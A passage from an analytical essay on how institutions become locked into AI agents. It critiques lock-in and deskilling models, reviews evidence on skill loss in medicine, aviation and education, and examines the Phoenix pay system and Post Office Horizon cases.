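There is strong evidence that light water persisted but much weaker evidence that it was inferior. Nobody built and improved the alternatives on the same scale, so their costs as mature technologies are unknown. Arthur made the general point that if a technology improves with use, its superiority is partly a result of its adoption, so comparing it with an undeveloped rival is unfair. He suggested that steam cars might have matched petrol cars if engineers had given them equal attention.

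Light water reactors dominated other designs, but nuclear power's share of world energy still fell. An industry can be locked into one version of a technology even as its customers rely less on the technology overall. Similarly, if a single supplier dominated the market for AI agents, that would be little evidence that institutions could not go back to human work.

### A dilemma that coordination alone does not end

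Two models from 2026 apply these ideas to AI. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, considers people who must decide how carefully to check an AI system's work, and revises Arthur's payoff to

U(n) = P(n)/C + r n

Here n is the number of people who delegate, P(n) is the quality of the result, C is the effort it takes, and r is the gain from doing the same as others. In Arthur's model, returns rise with adoption, but in Hila's version, quality falls as more people delegate, because errors spread unnoticed and people lose the ability to judge the output. Adoption can therefore continue even as results get worse for everyone.

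Hila gives no values, so the following ones are invented. Suppose careful work has a quality of 0.95 and takes one unit of effort. Delegated work takes half a unit, and its quality is 0.9 if hardly anyone else delegates and 0.4 if everyone does. Doing the same as everyone else adds 0.3.

| | Everyone else checks | Everyone else delegates |
|---|---|---|
| One person checks | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| One person delegates | 1.80 | 1.10 |

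Hila models the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Each person does better by delegating, whatever the others do, but all of them would be better off if everyone checked.

Hila calls the result "delegation lock-in", but it differs from Arthur's kind. In the threshold equation, if enough adopters withdraw together, the rest follow. The prisoner's dilemma has no such threshold, because each person does better by delegating at every level of adoption. Even if everyone agreed to start checking again, each would gain by going back to delegation, so the agreement would need permanent enforcement. A regulator who mistook this situation for one with a threshold might organise a single joint withdrawal, only for institutions to drift back to delegating.

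Hila describes a critical level of adoption at which quality starts to deteriorate, but this need not be the level at which leaving becomes impossible. The equation is also inconsistent with the text, because quality falls at every level of adoption in the equation but can rise at first according to the text.

Hila considers full delegation only one of several plausible outcomes. A minority may keep checking the AI system's decisions, or institutions may impose standards that change the payoffs. Even delegation lock-in may be temporary if enough undetected errors accumulate. The minority is especially relevant to rollback because people who still check an AI system's decisions properly can probably make those decisions themselves.

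### Human skill and an AI capability of 0.85

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, come closer to modelling the fallback. Their model follows human skill H and the fraction of tasks delegated to AI, D, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI's capability K is also a fraction, with 1 equal to an expert:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

In the first equation, people learn at a rate α by doing the tasks they have not delegated, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. They forget at a rate β as they delegate. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill start learning again. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are, with sensitivity γ. They also respond, with strength δ, to the average level of delegation around them, D̄.

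When K is below 1, meaning the AI is not yet as good as an expert, the equations have two stable outcomes. Either people keep all their skill and delegate nothing, or they delegate everything and have no skill left. The outcome depends on where they start. The skilled outcome stops being stable only when K reaches 1, so in the equations themselves, the tipping point is an AI as good as an expert.

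The figure of 0.85 comes from a simulation of 100 people with random variation. Final average skill is above 0.80 when K is below 0.80, but it is 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95. Park and colleagues attribute the early collapse to random fluctuations that push people towards dependence. The starting point probably matters too. The simulated people start with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate 10% of their tasks, so an AI at 0.85 is better than most of them from the start. Park and colleagues report that skill stayed near 1 for every K below 1 in a separate run of the equations, which started with a skill of 0.95 and 2% delegation. The simulation also has a setting for the AI's scope, which does not appear in either equation.

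Under the paper's equation and the simulation's rates (α = 0.05, β = 0.03), people who delegate everything lose half their skill in about 23 time steps. If people with no skill stop using AI, they regain half of full skill in about 92 steps, four times as long. These results do not support the paper's description of the loss as practically irreversible, with recovery orders of magnitude slower than decline. The supplement gives a recovery time of about 2,000 steps, apparently because it ignores that learning speeds up as skill returns, while the main text gives 78.

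Other features of the model favour dependence. Full dependence is stable for any positive K, so people with no skill would go on delegating everything to an AI that had become almost useless. Social pressure can only increase delegation, so nobody ever objects to AI or campaigns against it. *Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises scenarios of gradual AI harm for a similar omission, because they include feedback that makes the danger worse but not the opposition that might stop or reverse it.

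Park and colleagues also simulate a rule that people must do some tasks without AI. At K = 0.9, requiring this for 20% of tasks raises final skill from 0.159 to 0.305, which they report as a 92% improvement. That is still less than a third of full skill, and getting above half takes a 40% requirement. If the model were right, occasional practice days would not be enough to maintain a usable fallback.

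The empirical support is thin. The authors estimate β separately for education, endoscopy, navigation and aviation, each time from a single decline measured in a study of skill loss. A single rate can always reproduce a single decline exactly, as they acknowledge, so these fits do not test the model. Some of the declines are also rough conversions from other measures. For aviation, they treat the 38% of pilots who failed a task as a 38% loss of skill.

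Their main check uses mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international school tests, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They report that the model fits 102 scores with an R² of 0.946, using three parameters. The true count is probably higher, because the equation needs a starting skill for each country. The fitted decline is driven by internet use, and almost all of the data predate ChatGPT. They also supply each country's internet use as an input, so the check tests only the first equation and not the feedback from skill to delegation, without which the model has no threshold. They concede that other causes, such as the pandemic and changes to the curriculum, could have lowered scores.

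Applying the threshold to current AI raises a more basic problem. Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing an AI model's scores on four professional and academic tests by those of human experts. On this measure, GPT-3.5 was at 0.57, and GPT-4 was already past the threshold in March 2023, at 0.86. A less generous estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result lowers its K to 0.83, but every later model in their table is at 0.94 or above. If the threshold were real and the tests measured the right thing, human skill should have been heading for collapse since 2023 or 2024 wherever people could delegate freely to these systems. But the time steps in Park and colleagues' model do not correspond to months or years, so it gives no date by which the collapse should be visible, and the absence of a collapse so far cannot refute it.

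Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis. They name two findings that would support it, a sudden drop in human skill as AI improves and a failure of skill to recover after people stop using AI. An institution could check for the second after any rollback.

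## What makes an AI agent hard to remove from a workflow?

An AI agent becomes hard to remove mainly because the institution changes around it. The lock-in models reduce these changes to one or two quantities, such as human skill. In a real workplace, staff leave, those who remain get out of practice, managers redesign the process, other systems come to depend on the agent, the volume of work grows, and outsiders get used to the agent's speed. The loss of staff probably matters most, and it can happen even if nobody is dismissed. Evidence of skill loss is fairly good for learners but contested for experienced professionals, and there is very little evidence on whether lost skill returns.

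### Staff leave and nobody replaces them

Suppose the benefits office with 100 clerks stops hiring once its agents take over, and clerks leave at 19% a year, as examiners did in the state disability offices. The office has 81 clerks after one year and 53 after three. After about three years and eight months, it falls below 46, the minimum it needs to roll back the agents within the six-month limit. If slower hiring and training raise that minimum to 78, the office falls below it in 14 months.

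Firms do seem to be losing junior staff in this way. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the largest US payroll company and found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers was stable. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that the relative fall had reached 19% by June 2026. Since November 2022, employment in this age group had fallen 11% in the most exposed occupations and risen 10% in the least exposed. The fall is confined to occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a study of firms that adopted AI, in which junior employment fell mainly because the firms hired fewer people rather than because more people left.

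Researchers disagree about whether AI caused the decline in junior hiring. The same paper cites Danish research that found AI adoption was not the main driver, and an analysis of US job advertisements in which junior and senior postings fell roughly in parallel from a peak in spring 2022. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) notes that entry-level jobs exposed to AI were already weakening in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Remote work may also be a cause. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites evidence that the link between AI and junior hiring weakens after accounting for remote work, although Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found the same pattern when they excluded jobs that people can do remotely.

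The cause matters for forecasting, since a fall caused by high interest rates could reverse without anyone doing anything about AI. It matters less to an institution that needs to remove its agents, because the institution lacks the people it failed to train, whatever the cause.

Hiring would undo the loss, and it might be fairly easy this year, because an institution could probably find some people who already know the work. According to *The Capability Transfer*, people with at least three years' experience sent 76% of applications for US entry-level jobs in May 2026. The supply of such people will shrink as they retire or change occupation, and fewer juniors are entering the field to replace them. Managers may still protect some junior posts. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, managers' stated willingness to use AI instead of hiring a junior was about half a point lower on a five-point scale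 when the tasks were complex. The study did not measure actual hiring decisions.

### The remaining staff get out of practice

An AI agent is hard to remove if the people who used to do its work can no longer do it, even if they are still employed. The best-known evidence of such skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres used the system on some days and not on others. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least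 one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done without AI.

The study was observational, and patients in the later group were slightly younger and more often male. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that other differences between the groups may remain, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. That argument is weak for the first measure, because the average fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This 20% drop is about the same proportion as the main result, and the study was too small to rule out chance. The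 number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change, which is a better reason for doubt.

A longer study, described in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), followed 53 endoscopists for three years and found no loss of skill. Those who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in examinations without AI, and the others did not change significantly. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that it was a single-centre study whose authors included developers of the AI system. In the Polish study, the centres were still using the AI and each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, but the editorial describes the result as a fall after AI was withdrawn, especially among less experienced doctors.

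*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a test of recovery, a Norwegian trial in which thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and in 27.2% after it was removed. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal, not significantly different from the starting rate.

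Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may disappear once the AI is gone. This is plausible, but their trial can't show it. Nobody measured how the Norwegian doctors performed without AI during the months they were using it, so there may have been no loss to recover from. The result for experienced doctors is also compatible with a lasting fall to about 23%. And they used the AI for only about 180 examinations each, so the trial is weak evidence about an institution that has relied on AI for years.

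Evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes an experiment that gave nearly a thousand high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students using a version that resembled ordinary ChatGPT got 48% higher practice grades, but after losing access they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. Another version, with instructions designed to protect learning, raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the later loss.

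Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in adults after 10 to 15 minutes. In their better-controlled experiment on fractions, people who had just lost an AI assistant solved 71% of the test problems, against 77% for those who never had one. Those who had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. However, people chose how to use the assistant, so differences between the people may explain this gap. The test had three problems, given straight away and with no reward for correct answers, so it may have measured a brief loss of effort more than a loss of skill.

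Other experiments also suggest that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once they lost access to it, but how much they still reasoned for themselves predicted their later performance better than how often they asked. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which earlier access to AI did not harm later unassisted work and modestly helped less educated participants. However, the follow-up was about the same problem they had just worked on, so they may have remembered the AI's answers.

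These tools helped people who were still doing the task, whereas an agent may leave them with no practice at all. Airline cockpits are a closer comparison, because pilots can enter a whole route before take-off and let the flight computer follow it. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. Their ability to scan instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact. When they had to navigate without the computer, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon a landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and only one made no significant errors. All said they had been well trained in this kind of navigation, and none still practised it.

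Casner and colleagues had not tested the same pilots earlier, so these figures are error rates, which Park and colleagues misread as declines. Hand skills may also deteriorate. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of 126 airline pilots, found that precision in manual landing approaches differed between groups with different amounts of practice and training.

Skills can fade within months. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment in which pilots stopped flying for four months. Their control skills held up, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations deteriorated significantly. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, calls this kind of loss the most straightforward to treat, because people can resume the practice that AI displaced. Regulators could require regular work without AI. But this would only restore skills that people once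 had, and juniors who learned the job with an agent may never have acquired them.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes measuring lost skill by giving teams an AI checking tool in random order and regularly testing them without it. This would separate lost skill from changes in effort or case difficulty. If some teams later stopped using the tool, the same tests would show how quickly their skill recovered.

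### The process changes shape

An agent also becomes harder to remove when an institution rebuilds the work around it instead of using it as a substitute clerk. Bryan compares this to the electrification of factories. Electricity made little difference when it only replaced the old power source, and much more when owners redesigned their factories and eventually introduced the assembly line. Returning to the old power source would then have required rebuilding the factory as well. If agents are similar, the most valuable deployments will also be the hardest to undo.

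An AI system can be easy to remove before the workflow is redesigned around it. Zhou, who works in Stanford's endoscopy unit, reports that the unit tried an AI detection system for three months, found no improvement and stopped using it. The doctors had kept doing the whole examination themselves, so stopping required little more than switching the system off.

In an office redesigned around agents, the agents might handle claims in a different order, skip forms that existed only for human readers, and combine steps that used to belong to separate teams. Someone has to reconstruct the old procedure before clerks can follow it again. The people best able to do this are the ones who have left, so hiring the same number of new clerks would not fully make up for their loss.

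Individual workers can also lose track of how they used to work. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study, asked knowledge workers to do without language models for four days and found gaps in how they worked. The study was too short to show whether people would close those gaps.

Redesigning workflows around agents is probably slow. Bryan expects the benefits of agents to lag behind their technical ability, perhaps by many years, because organisations change slowly. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of the business version of ChatGPT done for OpenAI, concludes that firms are still learning how to fit AI into their workflows. Most institutions therefore still have time to write down how they work now. People also need to run through the written procedures occasionally, because manuals go out of date as forms, laws and computer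 systems change.

### Other systems come to depend on the agent

Once an agent works, people connect other systems to it. In the benefits office, the payment system might read the agent's decisions directly, and a fraud check might rely on the risk score it attaches to each claim. If the office removed the agent, it would have to replace each connection, even if it had plenty of clerks to process the claims. Staff can add a connection in an afternoon and forget about it for years, so the institution may not know how many it has.

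Prompts and tests make it more expensive to replace a vendor. Staff write prompts to suit one model, and a different model may respond to them differently, so staff have to test everything again. In a rollback, they can discard the prompts. The money spent on them is lost, but that doesn't make it harder to stop using the agent.

Certification requirements can make it harder to replace an agent's model or return to the manual process. The existing approval may cover the process with a particular model in it, and the approval for the manual process may have lapsed. Recertification was an issue for the Pentagon in 2026, when it set out to remove one supplier's AI.

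There is less evidence for this mechanism than for the loss of staff or skill, and most of the reasoning comes from experience with older software. The usual precautions probably work, such as keeping a list of the agent's connections and making sure that a person could enter a decision into every system the agent feeds.

### The work outgrows the people

An institution can keep all of its staff and still lose its fallback if agents let it take on more work than the staff can handle alone. Suppose the benefits office has kept all 100 clerks, but claims have increased because agents made applying easier, and the agents then have to stop. The table uses the first set of assumptions about hiring and training, and the office again adds clerks until it has 20% more than it needs to keep up with new claims.

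| Claims per month | Largest backlog | Longest wait for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | None | No added wait |
| 15,000 | 57,000 | 3.8 months |
| 20,000 | 111,000 | 5.6 months |
| 30,000 | 219,000 | 7.3 months |

At about 22,000 claims a month, the office exceeds the six-month legal limit, although it has never let a clerk go.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish breast-screening trial with about 106,000 participants, in which AI support reduced the work of reading scans by 44%. A clinic that used this saving to screen more women could handle 79% more scans with the same staff. If it then had to give up the AI, those staff could read only 56% of the larger number of scans.

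Use of AI is growing fast. Chatterji and colleagues found that the amount of text ChatGPT produced for business customers increased sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among firms that had already adopted it by the start of that period. But the amount of text is a poor measure of work, since longer answers to the same questions would also increase it. Nearly all of the text also came from ordinary chat, not from agents. The figures are evidence of how quickly volume could grow, but they don't measure how much work people would have to take back if agents were removed.

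Software has an additional problem, because unreviewed code accumulates. Engineers normally review one another's changes before putting them into use. Suppose a team can properly review 50 changes a week, and its agents submit 200. If the team accepts them all, after a year it will have 7,800 changes that nobody has properly read. Removing the agents would stop the backlog from growing, but reviewing it would take the team three years, during which it could review nothing else.

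Engineers who use AI may be less able to read code themselves. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers, in which those with AI help were worse at reading code, understanding it and finding its faults. Chatterji and colleagues report that early-career workers send many more messages to ChatGPT than senior ones, so the people who would replace today's experts are also the heaviest users.

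A cap would prevent most of this. The team could accept only as many changes as it can review, and the benefits office could hire as claims increase, though both would lose some of what made the agents attractive. Undoing the growth later is harder because it means turning people away or abandoning software that customers use.

### Others get used to the speed

The last mechanism is a change in the law, which is outside the institution's control. If agents decide claims in a day, legislators may see no reason to allow six months. If they reduce the limit to three months, then under the first set of assumptions the benefits office must have kept 75 clerks, rather than 46, to be able to roll back legally. An office with 60 clerks could have removed its agents and still met the legal limit before the change, but not after it.

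Firms face the same pressure from customers and competitors. A bank that returns to manual loan decisions while its rivals answer in minutes will lose borrowers, unless the rivals go back too. In the threshold equation, this pressure would be part of r, the extra advantage of using agents when everyone else does.

Agents could also make it impossible for one side of a transaction to return to people alone. Bryan imagines agents negotiating a 20,000-page contract that covers more contingencies than any human could understand. He presents this as an obstacle to adoption, since it is unclear who would sign it. But if firms did start signing such contracts, no human department could take over the negotiations, and a firm that removed its agent would need its partners to accept simpler contracts.

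The claim that faster service makes an AI agent harder to remove rests mostly on argument, and nobody seems to have measured the size of the effect. The pressure to keep the agent can build as quickly as people rewrite laws and contracts to require the faster service, and they can relax it by rewriting them again. A contract could allow slower service during a rollback, and a regulator could suspend deadlines for a whole sector at once.

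### What is different about agents

Most of these mechanisms apply to any software. Long before language models existed, databases replaced office clerks and flight computers left pilots with less practice. Faster service and connections to other systems also made older software hard to remove.

AI agents are harder to remove than conventional software partly because they can do work that requires judgement. People need longer to learn such work, so it takes longer to rebuild the staff. It is also harder to find out how an agent made its decisions. An engineer can read the code of conventional software to see how it decides a claim, but an agent built on a language model may handle an unusual claim in a way that nobody has written down, so a clerk who takes over has to work out a new rule. Agents can also create work by submitting code or drafting contracts that somebody then has to deal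 with.

In one respect, some agents may be easier to remove than older software, because they can operate the same screens and forms that people use. An institution can install such an agent without changing anything else, and a clerk can pick up where the agent stopped as long as the screens and forms remain. This advantage disappears once the institution redesigns the process to suit the agent.

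## Which institutions found that they could not undo an automation?

Canada's federal government and the British Post Office both kept using faulty software for years after deciding to replace it. The Canadian government gave up most of the staff it needed to run its old payroll system before the new one had paid anyone. The Post Office replaced its paper accounts with a computer system more than a decade before it first tried to replace that system. Neither system was an AI agent, but official investigators have examined both in unusual detail, so it is possible to ask when going back stopped being practical.

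One way to find out whether an institution could still have undone an automation is to establish four dates: when it first used the system, when it used the system everywhere, when it dismantled the fallback, and when somebody first seriously wanted to stop. If the fallback still existed on that last date, a rollback should have been possible. If it was already gone, the institution probably passed the point of no return while dismantling it. Comparing the time of the dismantling with the dates of first and full use shows whether adoption share would have given any warning.

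### Canada dismisses its pay advisers

In 2009, the Canadian government decided to replace the 40-year-old software that calculated its employees' pay. *The Phoenix Pay Problem* (Standing Senate Committee on National Finance, 2018) quotes a 2007 departmental report that described the old system's outdated technology and its reliance on experts who would soon retire. The government bought commercial payroll software, hired IBM to adapt it to about 80,000 pay rules, and called the result Phoenix. It also moved the pay work of 46 departments and agencies to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick.

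Compensation advisers had done this work, processing changes to pay and correcting errors. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the plan eliminated about 1,200 of their positions and created 460 at Miramichi, plus 90 other jobs. The remaining 55 departments and agencies kept about 800 advisers of their own. The government expected to save $70 million a year, mainly by employing fewer advisers (amounts in this case are in Canadian dollars unless noted).

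The Canadian government planned to collect the full saving in the first year. *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative*, a study by Goss Gilroy that the government commissioned, reports that more than 700 pay advisers therefore received notices in October 2014, effective on 1 April 2016. Many found other jobs before then, and very few agreed to move to the new pay centre in Miramichi. Most of the centre's recruits were new to the work, which people Goss Gilroy interviewed said can take several years to master.

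By July 2015, the department in charge knew that each adviser at Miramichi could handle only about 150 employees' files. Advisers had averaged 184 before the move. The plan assumed they would handle 200 after the move and 400 once Phoenix was running. The department neither hired more advisers nor revised the plan.

The software was not ready either. To stay within budget, the project's executives had removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay. In June 2015, they cancelled a trial with one department because Phoenix had major defects and they could not reschedule the trial without delaying the launch. The advisers' dismissals had in effect set a deadline for the software. IBM told the senators that it had proposed a delay to the summer of 2016, but that government managers insisted on April at the latest because the advisers already had their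 notices. Goss Gilroy adds that postponing the dismissals would have broken collective agreements unless officials at the highest level sought an exception.

### The launch, and the question of going back

Shortly before Phoenix launched, the consulting company Gartner advised the government to start with a few departments that had simple pay, and to run the old system in parallel in case it failed. The Auditor General of Canada found that the executives did not consider this advice. Their contingency plan was untested and less than two weeks old, and in all but one of its scenarios Phoenix would keep running while staff fixed the problem. Officials had warned senior colleagues in January 2016 that a delay might leave too little money and too few advisers to keep the old system going.

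Phoenix began paying 120,000 people in 34 departments and agencies on 24 February 2016, and another 170,000 in the other 67 on 21 April. About 30% of employees had errors in their pay on 6 April 2016, and 51% did a year later. By June 2017, the government owed $228 million to 51,000 people it had underpaid, and had overpaid 59,000 others by $295 million.

*A Message from Debi Daviau about the Phoenix Pay System* (Daviau, 2016) explains that a union president wrote to the minister, Judy Foote, on 15 April 2016, six days before the second launch, to ask for a postponement. That September, Foote told the Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates (*Evidence*, 2016) that she had asked whether the government could go back. Officials had told her no, because 700 advisers had gone and other systems had changed, and had said that the two payroll systems could not run at once. In a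 further answer on openparliament.ca, she said that former advisers now had other jobs and could not return. Her successor, Carla Qualtrough, told the senators that by early 2016 there "was not an existing system to stay with".

There is reason for some caution about these statements, because the advice came from the department that had recommended the launch, and both ministers had reasons to present it as unavoidable. In an exchange recorded on openparliament.ca, an opposition member pointed out that the old and new systems had run side by side from February to April. Jean Goulet of the Auditor General's office told the senators that a return to the old system might have been possible "for a while", but the auditors had not checked.

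The Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* found that the department took four months to recognise that there were serious pay problems, and about another year to understand them better. By the time it recognised them, every department was using Phoenix and the advisers' notices had taken effect.

### Departments that kept their advisers

All 101 departments and agencies used Phoenix, but only some had lost their advisers, so the two groups can be roughly compared. Foote testified that the 55 with their own advisers were not having the same difficulty (openparliament.ca). Statistics Canada, which kept its advisers, told the Standing Senate Committee on National Finance that 20% of its 7,500 employees had experienced a pay problem. Correctional Service Canada, which laid off all its compensation staff, paid more than two-thirds of its employees incorrectly.

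The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of keeping advisers, because prison staff work shifts and overtime, which Phoenix handled badly. Keeping staff also does not guarantee a successful launch. The health service in Queensland, Australia, increased its payroll staff from 550 to 650 to help build and test a new system, but the system still failed and the service had to expand the staff to 900. It spent 1.2 billion Australian dollars over eight years and continued to have problems. Even so, Canada's departments had all adopted Phoenix to the same extent, and those that had kept people who understood the work seem to have coped better.

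Hiring did not quickly restore the government's ability to process pay. By April 2018, the pay centre and its satellite offices had 1,115 people processing pay, nearly as many as the 1,200 adviser positions the government had cut. But more than a third of them had joined that winter or spring, and almost 600,000 pay requests were waiting, so the number of staff was a misleading measure of the government's ability to do the work.

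### Ten years with Phoenix

In 2018, the government estimated that Phoenix would cost $2.2 billion more than planned over seven years. By June 2025, a senior official put the cost of fixing the problems at more than $5 billion, according to the Global Payroll Association's *[Canada] Auditor General to probe federal pay system modernisation*. If the government had kept the advisers for another year, it would have given up roughly $70 million in expected savings, plus the cost of extending the project.

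The Canadian government announced in its 2018 budget that it would eventually replace its Phoenix pay system, but the errors Phoenix had caused delayed its removal. The Parliamentary Budget Officer (2019) assumed that no new system could start before 2023, because staff first had to correct the pay records. The Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) reported that more than 233,000 transactions, affecting over 133,000 employees, were still overdue in September 2025, and warned that existing errors could carry over into the new system. An AI agent that had decided claims wrongly for years could create the same obstacle, because the clerks taking over would have to work from records containing its mistakes.

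The government confirmed in May 2025 that the replacement is a commercial system called Dayforce. Unless another source is named, the following figures come from Public Services and Procurement Canada's briefing for a parliamentary hearing, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026).

| | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Transactions waiting in March | 206,000, down from a peak of about 633,000 in January 2018 (Senate committee) |
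| Of these, more than a year old | 92,000 |
| Start of full testing of Dayforce | Planned for summer 2026 |
| First three organisations to switch | Planned for 2027 to 2028 |
| Last departments to switch | About 2031, brought forward from 2034 (Auditor General) |
| Preliminary cost of the replacement | More than $4.2 billion, excluding some of the departments' costs (Auditor General) |

The first three organisations have only about 30,000 of the 431,000 employees, according to *Government moves forward with Dayforce*, a statement from Daviau's union, PIPSC. Spending so far has been much lower than the full estimate. Global News reported that the government had spent $280 million on the replacement from 2018 to 2023 and had budgeted $566 million into 2027.

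The government plans to run Phoenix and Dayforce at the same time until the last department switches. Officials had told Foote in 2016 that running two payroll systems was impossible. Running both is expensive, which is partly why the government shortened the schedule, but it is evidently feasible with enough money and staff.

Dayforce is another vendor's system, and the government does not plan to bring back the old one. Staff still manually handled 79,000 of the 104,000 transactions that the pay centre processed in the month to 25 March 2026. The department now wants to use AI to automate more of them. This could help clear the backlog, but if the department then cut its advisers again, it would recreate the weakness that made Phoenix so hard to leave.

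### The Post Office keeps Horizon

Horizon is the accounting and sales system in British post offices. It was developed by ICL, a computer company owned by Fujitsu, and the Post Office began installing it nationwide in 1999. By about 2001, it had replaced paper accounts across the network. Most branches were run by self-employed subpostmasters, who had to cover any shortfall in their accounts. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist, but the Post Office still demanded the money and prosecuted people for theft and false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

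In December 2019, the High Court ruled in *Bates v Post Office*, a case brought by 555 claimants, that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon system could cause shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so. The judge found that the original version of Horizon, used until 2010, was far from robust, and he had doubts about its successor. He accepted that the version in use since 2017 was much better.

This partly explains why Horizon survived the judgment. The worst harm came from treating its figures as proof of crime, and the Post Office could stop doing that without removing the software. It had already stopped bringing its own prosecutions. Keeping an improved version was also less alarming than keeping the original would have been.

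Another reason is that the Post Office no longer had a practical way to run its branches without a computer system, so its realistic choice was between Horizon and another system. Thousands of branches were taking card payments and handling deposits for banks, and both services need an electronic connection. Clerks could have recorded stamp sales on paper, but they could not have checked a customer's bank balance that way.

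Replacing Horizon proved difficult too. The Post Office abandoned an attempt with IBM in the mid-2010s. In 2021, it announced a new system to be developed largely in-house. The estimated cost rose from £180 million to £1.1 billion, and the expected completion date slipped to as late as 2030. Government reviewers rated the project unachievable, and the Post Office turned to buying existing software instead. It also gave up an attempt to move Horizon from Fujitsu's data centres to Amazon's cloud.

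The Post Office kept extending Fujitsu's contract, first to 2024, then 2025, then March 2026. In 2025, it invited separate bids to take over support for Horizon and to supply its replacement. The plan allowed for Horizon to stay in use beyond 2026 even if Fujitsu no longer ran it, so a supplier can be easier to remove than its software.

### When did going back become impracticable?

| | Phoenix | Horizon |
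|---|---|---|
| First use | 24 February 2016 | 1999, when national installation began |
| Full use | 21 April 2016 | About 2001 |
| Dismantling of the fallback | October 2014 to April 2016 | From 1999, as branches gave up paper accounts and later added electronic services |
| First serious wish to stop | April 2016 (a union), and by September 2016 (the minister) | Early 2000s (some subpostmasters), and the mid-2010s (the Post Office) |

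In Canada, the switch to the Phoenix pay system most likely became practically irreversible between the middle of 2015 and April 2016. When pay advisers received their layoff notices in October 2014, the government could still have kept most of them by reversing its decision. By early 2016, many had left, and officials were already citing the shortage of advisers as a reason not to delay Phoenix. The system's adoption share was zero until 24 February 2016 and about 41% after the first launch. That increase came too late to serve as a warning, because much of the capacity to return to the old system had gone before Phoenix was in use.

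The department could have predicted this from figures it had in July 2015. At 150 files each, the 460 advisers at Miramichi could handle 69,000 of the 184,000 employees in the 46 departments. The departments' own advisers were still looking after many of the others, but they were due to leave by April. After that, running the old system for everyone would have required about 770 more advisers at the same rate. This calculation ignores overtime and improvement with practice, but neither could have closed such a large gap quickly.

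It is less clear that cost made a return impossible, since the government eventually spent billions of dollars on staying with Phoenix, enough to pay for a great many advisers. Time was a greater obstacle, because employees needed their pay every two weeks and new advisers needed at least a year of training. The government might have been able to return after a year or two if it had kept the old software working and hired advisers immediately. But it would have had to maintain the old system while still trying to fix Phoenix, and to transfer two years of damaged records back.

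Horizon has no comparable date. In 2001, many subpostmasters could probably have gone back to the paper accounts they had kept only a year or two earlier. Some had already started complaining about unexplained shortfalls, but they had no power to stop using Horizon. Going back to paper became less realistic as subpostmasters retired and branches took on more electronic services. By the time the Post Office itself wanted to replace the system, it was no longer an option.

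The method's answer therefore depends on whose wish to stop counts. If the Post Office had taken the early complaints seriously, it might have discovered the faults while it still had a usable fallback. Instead, it defended the system for years and had little reason to ask how it would manage without the system. The people who had information that could have prompted a rollback could not order one.

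### How far the cases apply to AI agents

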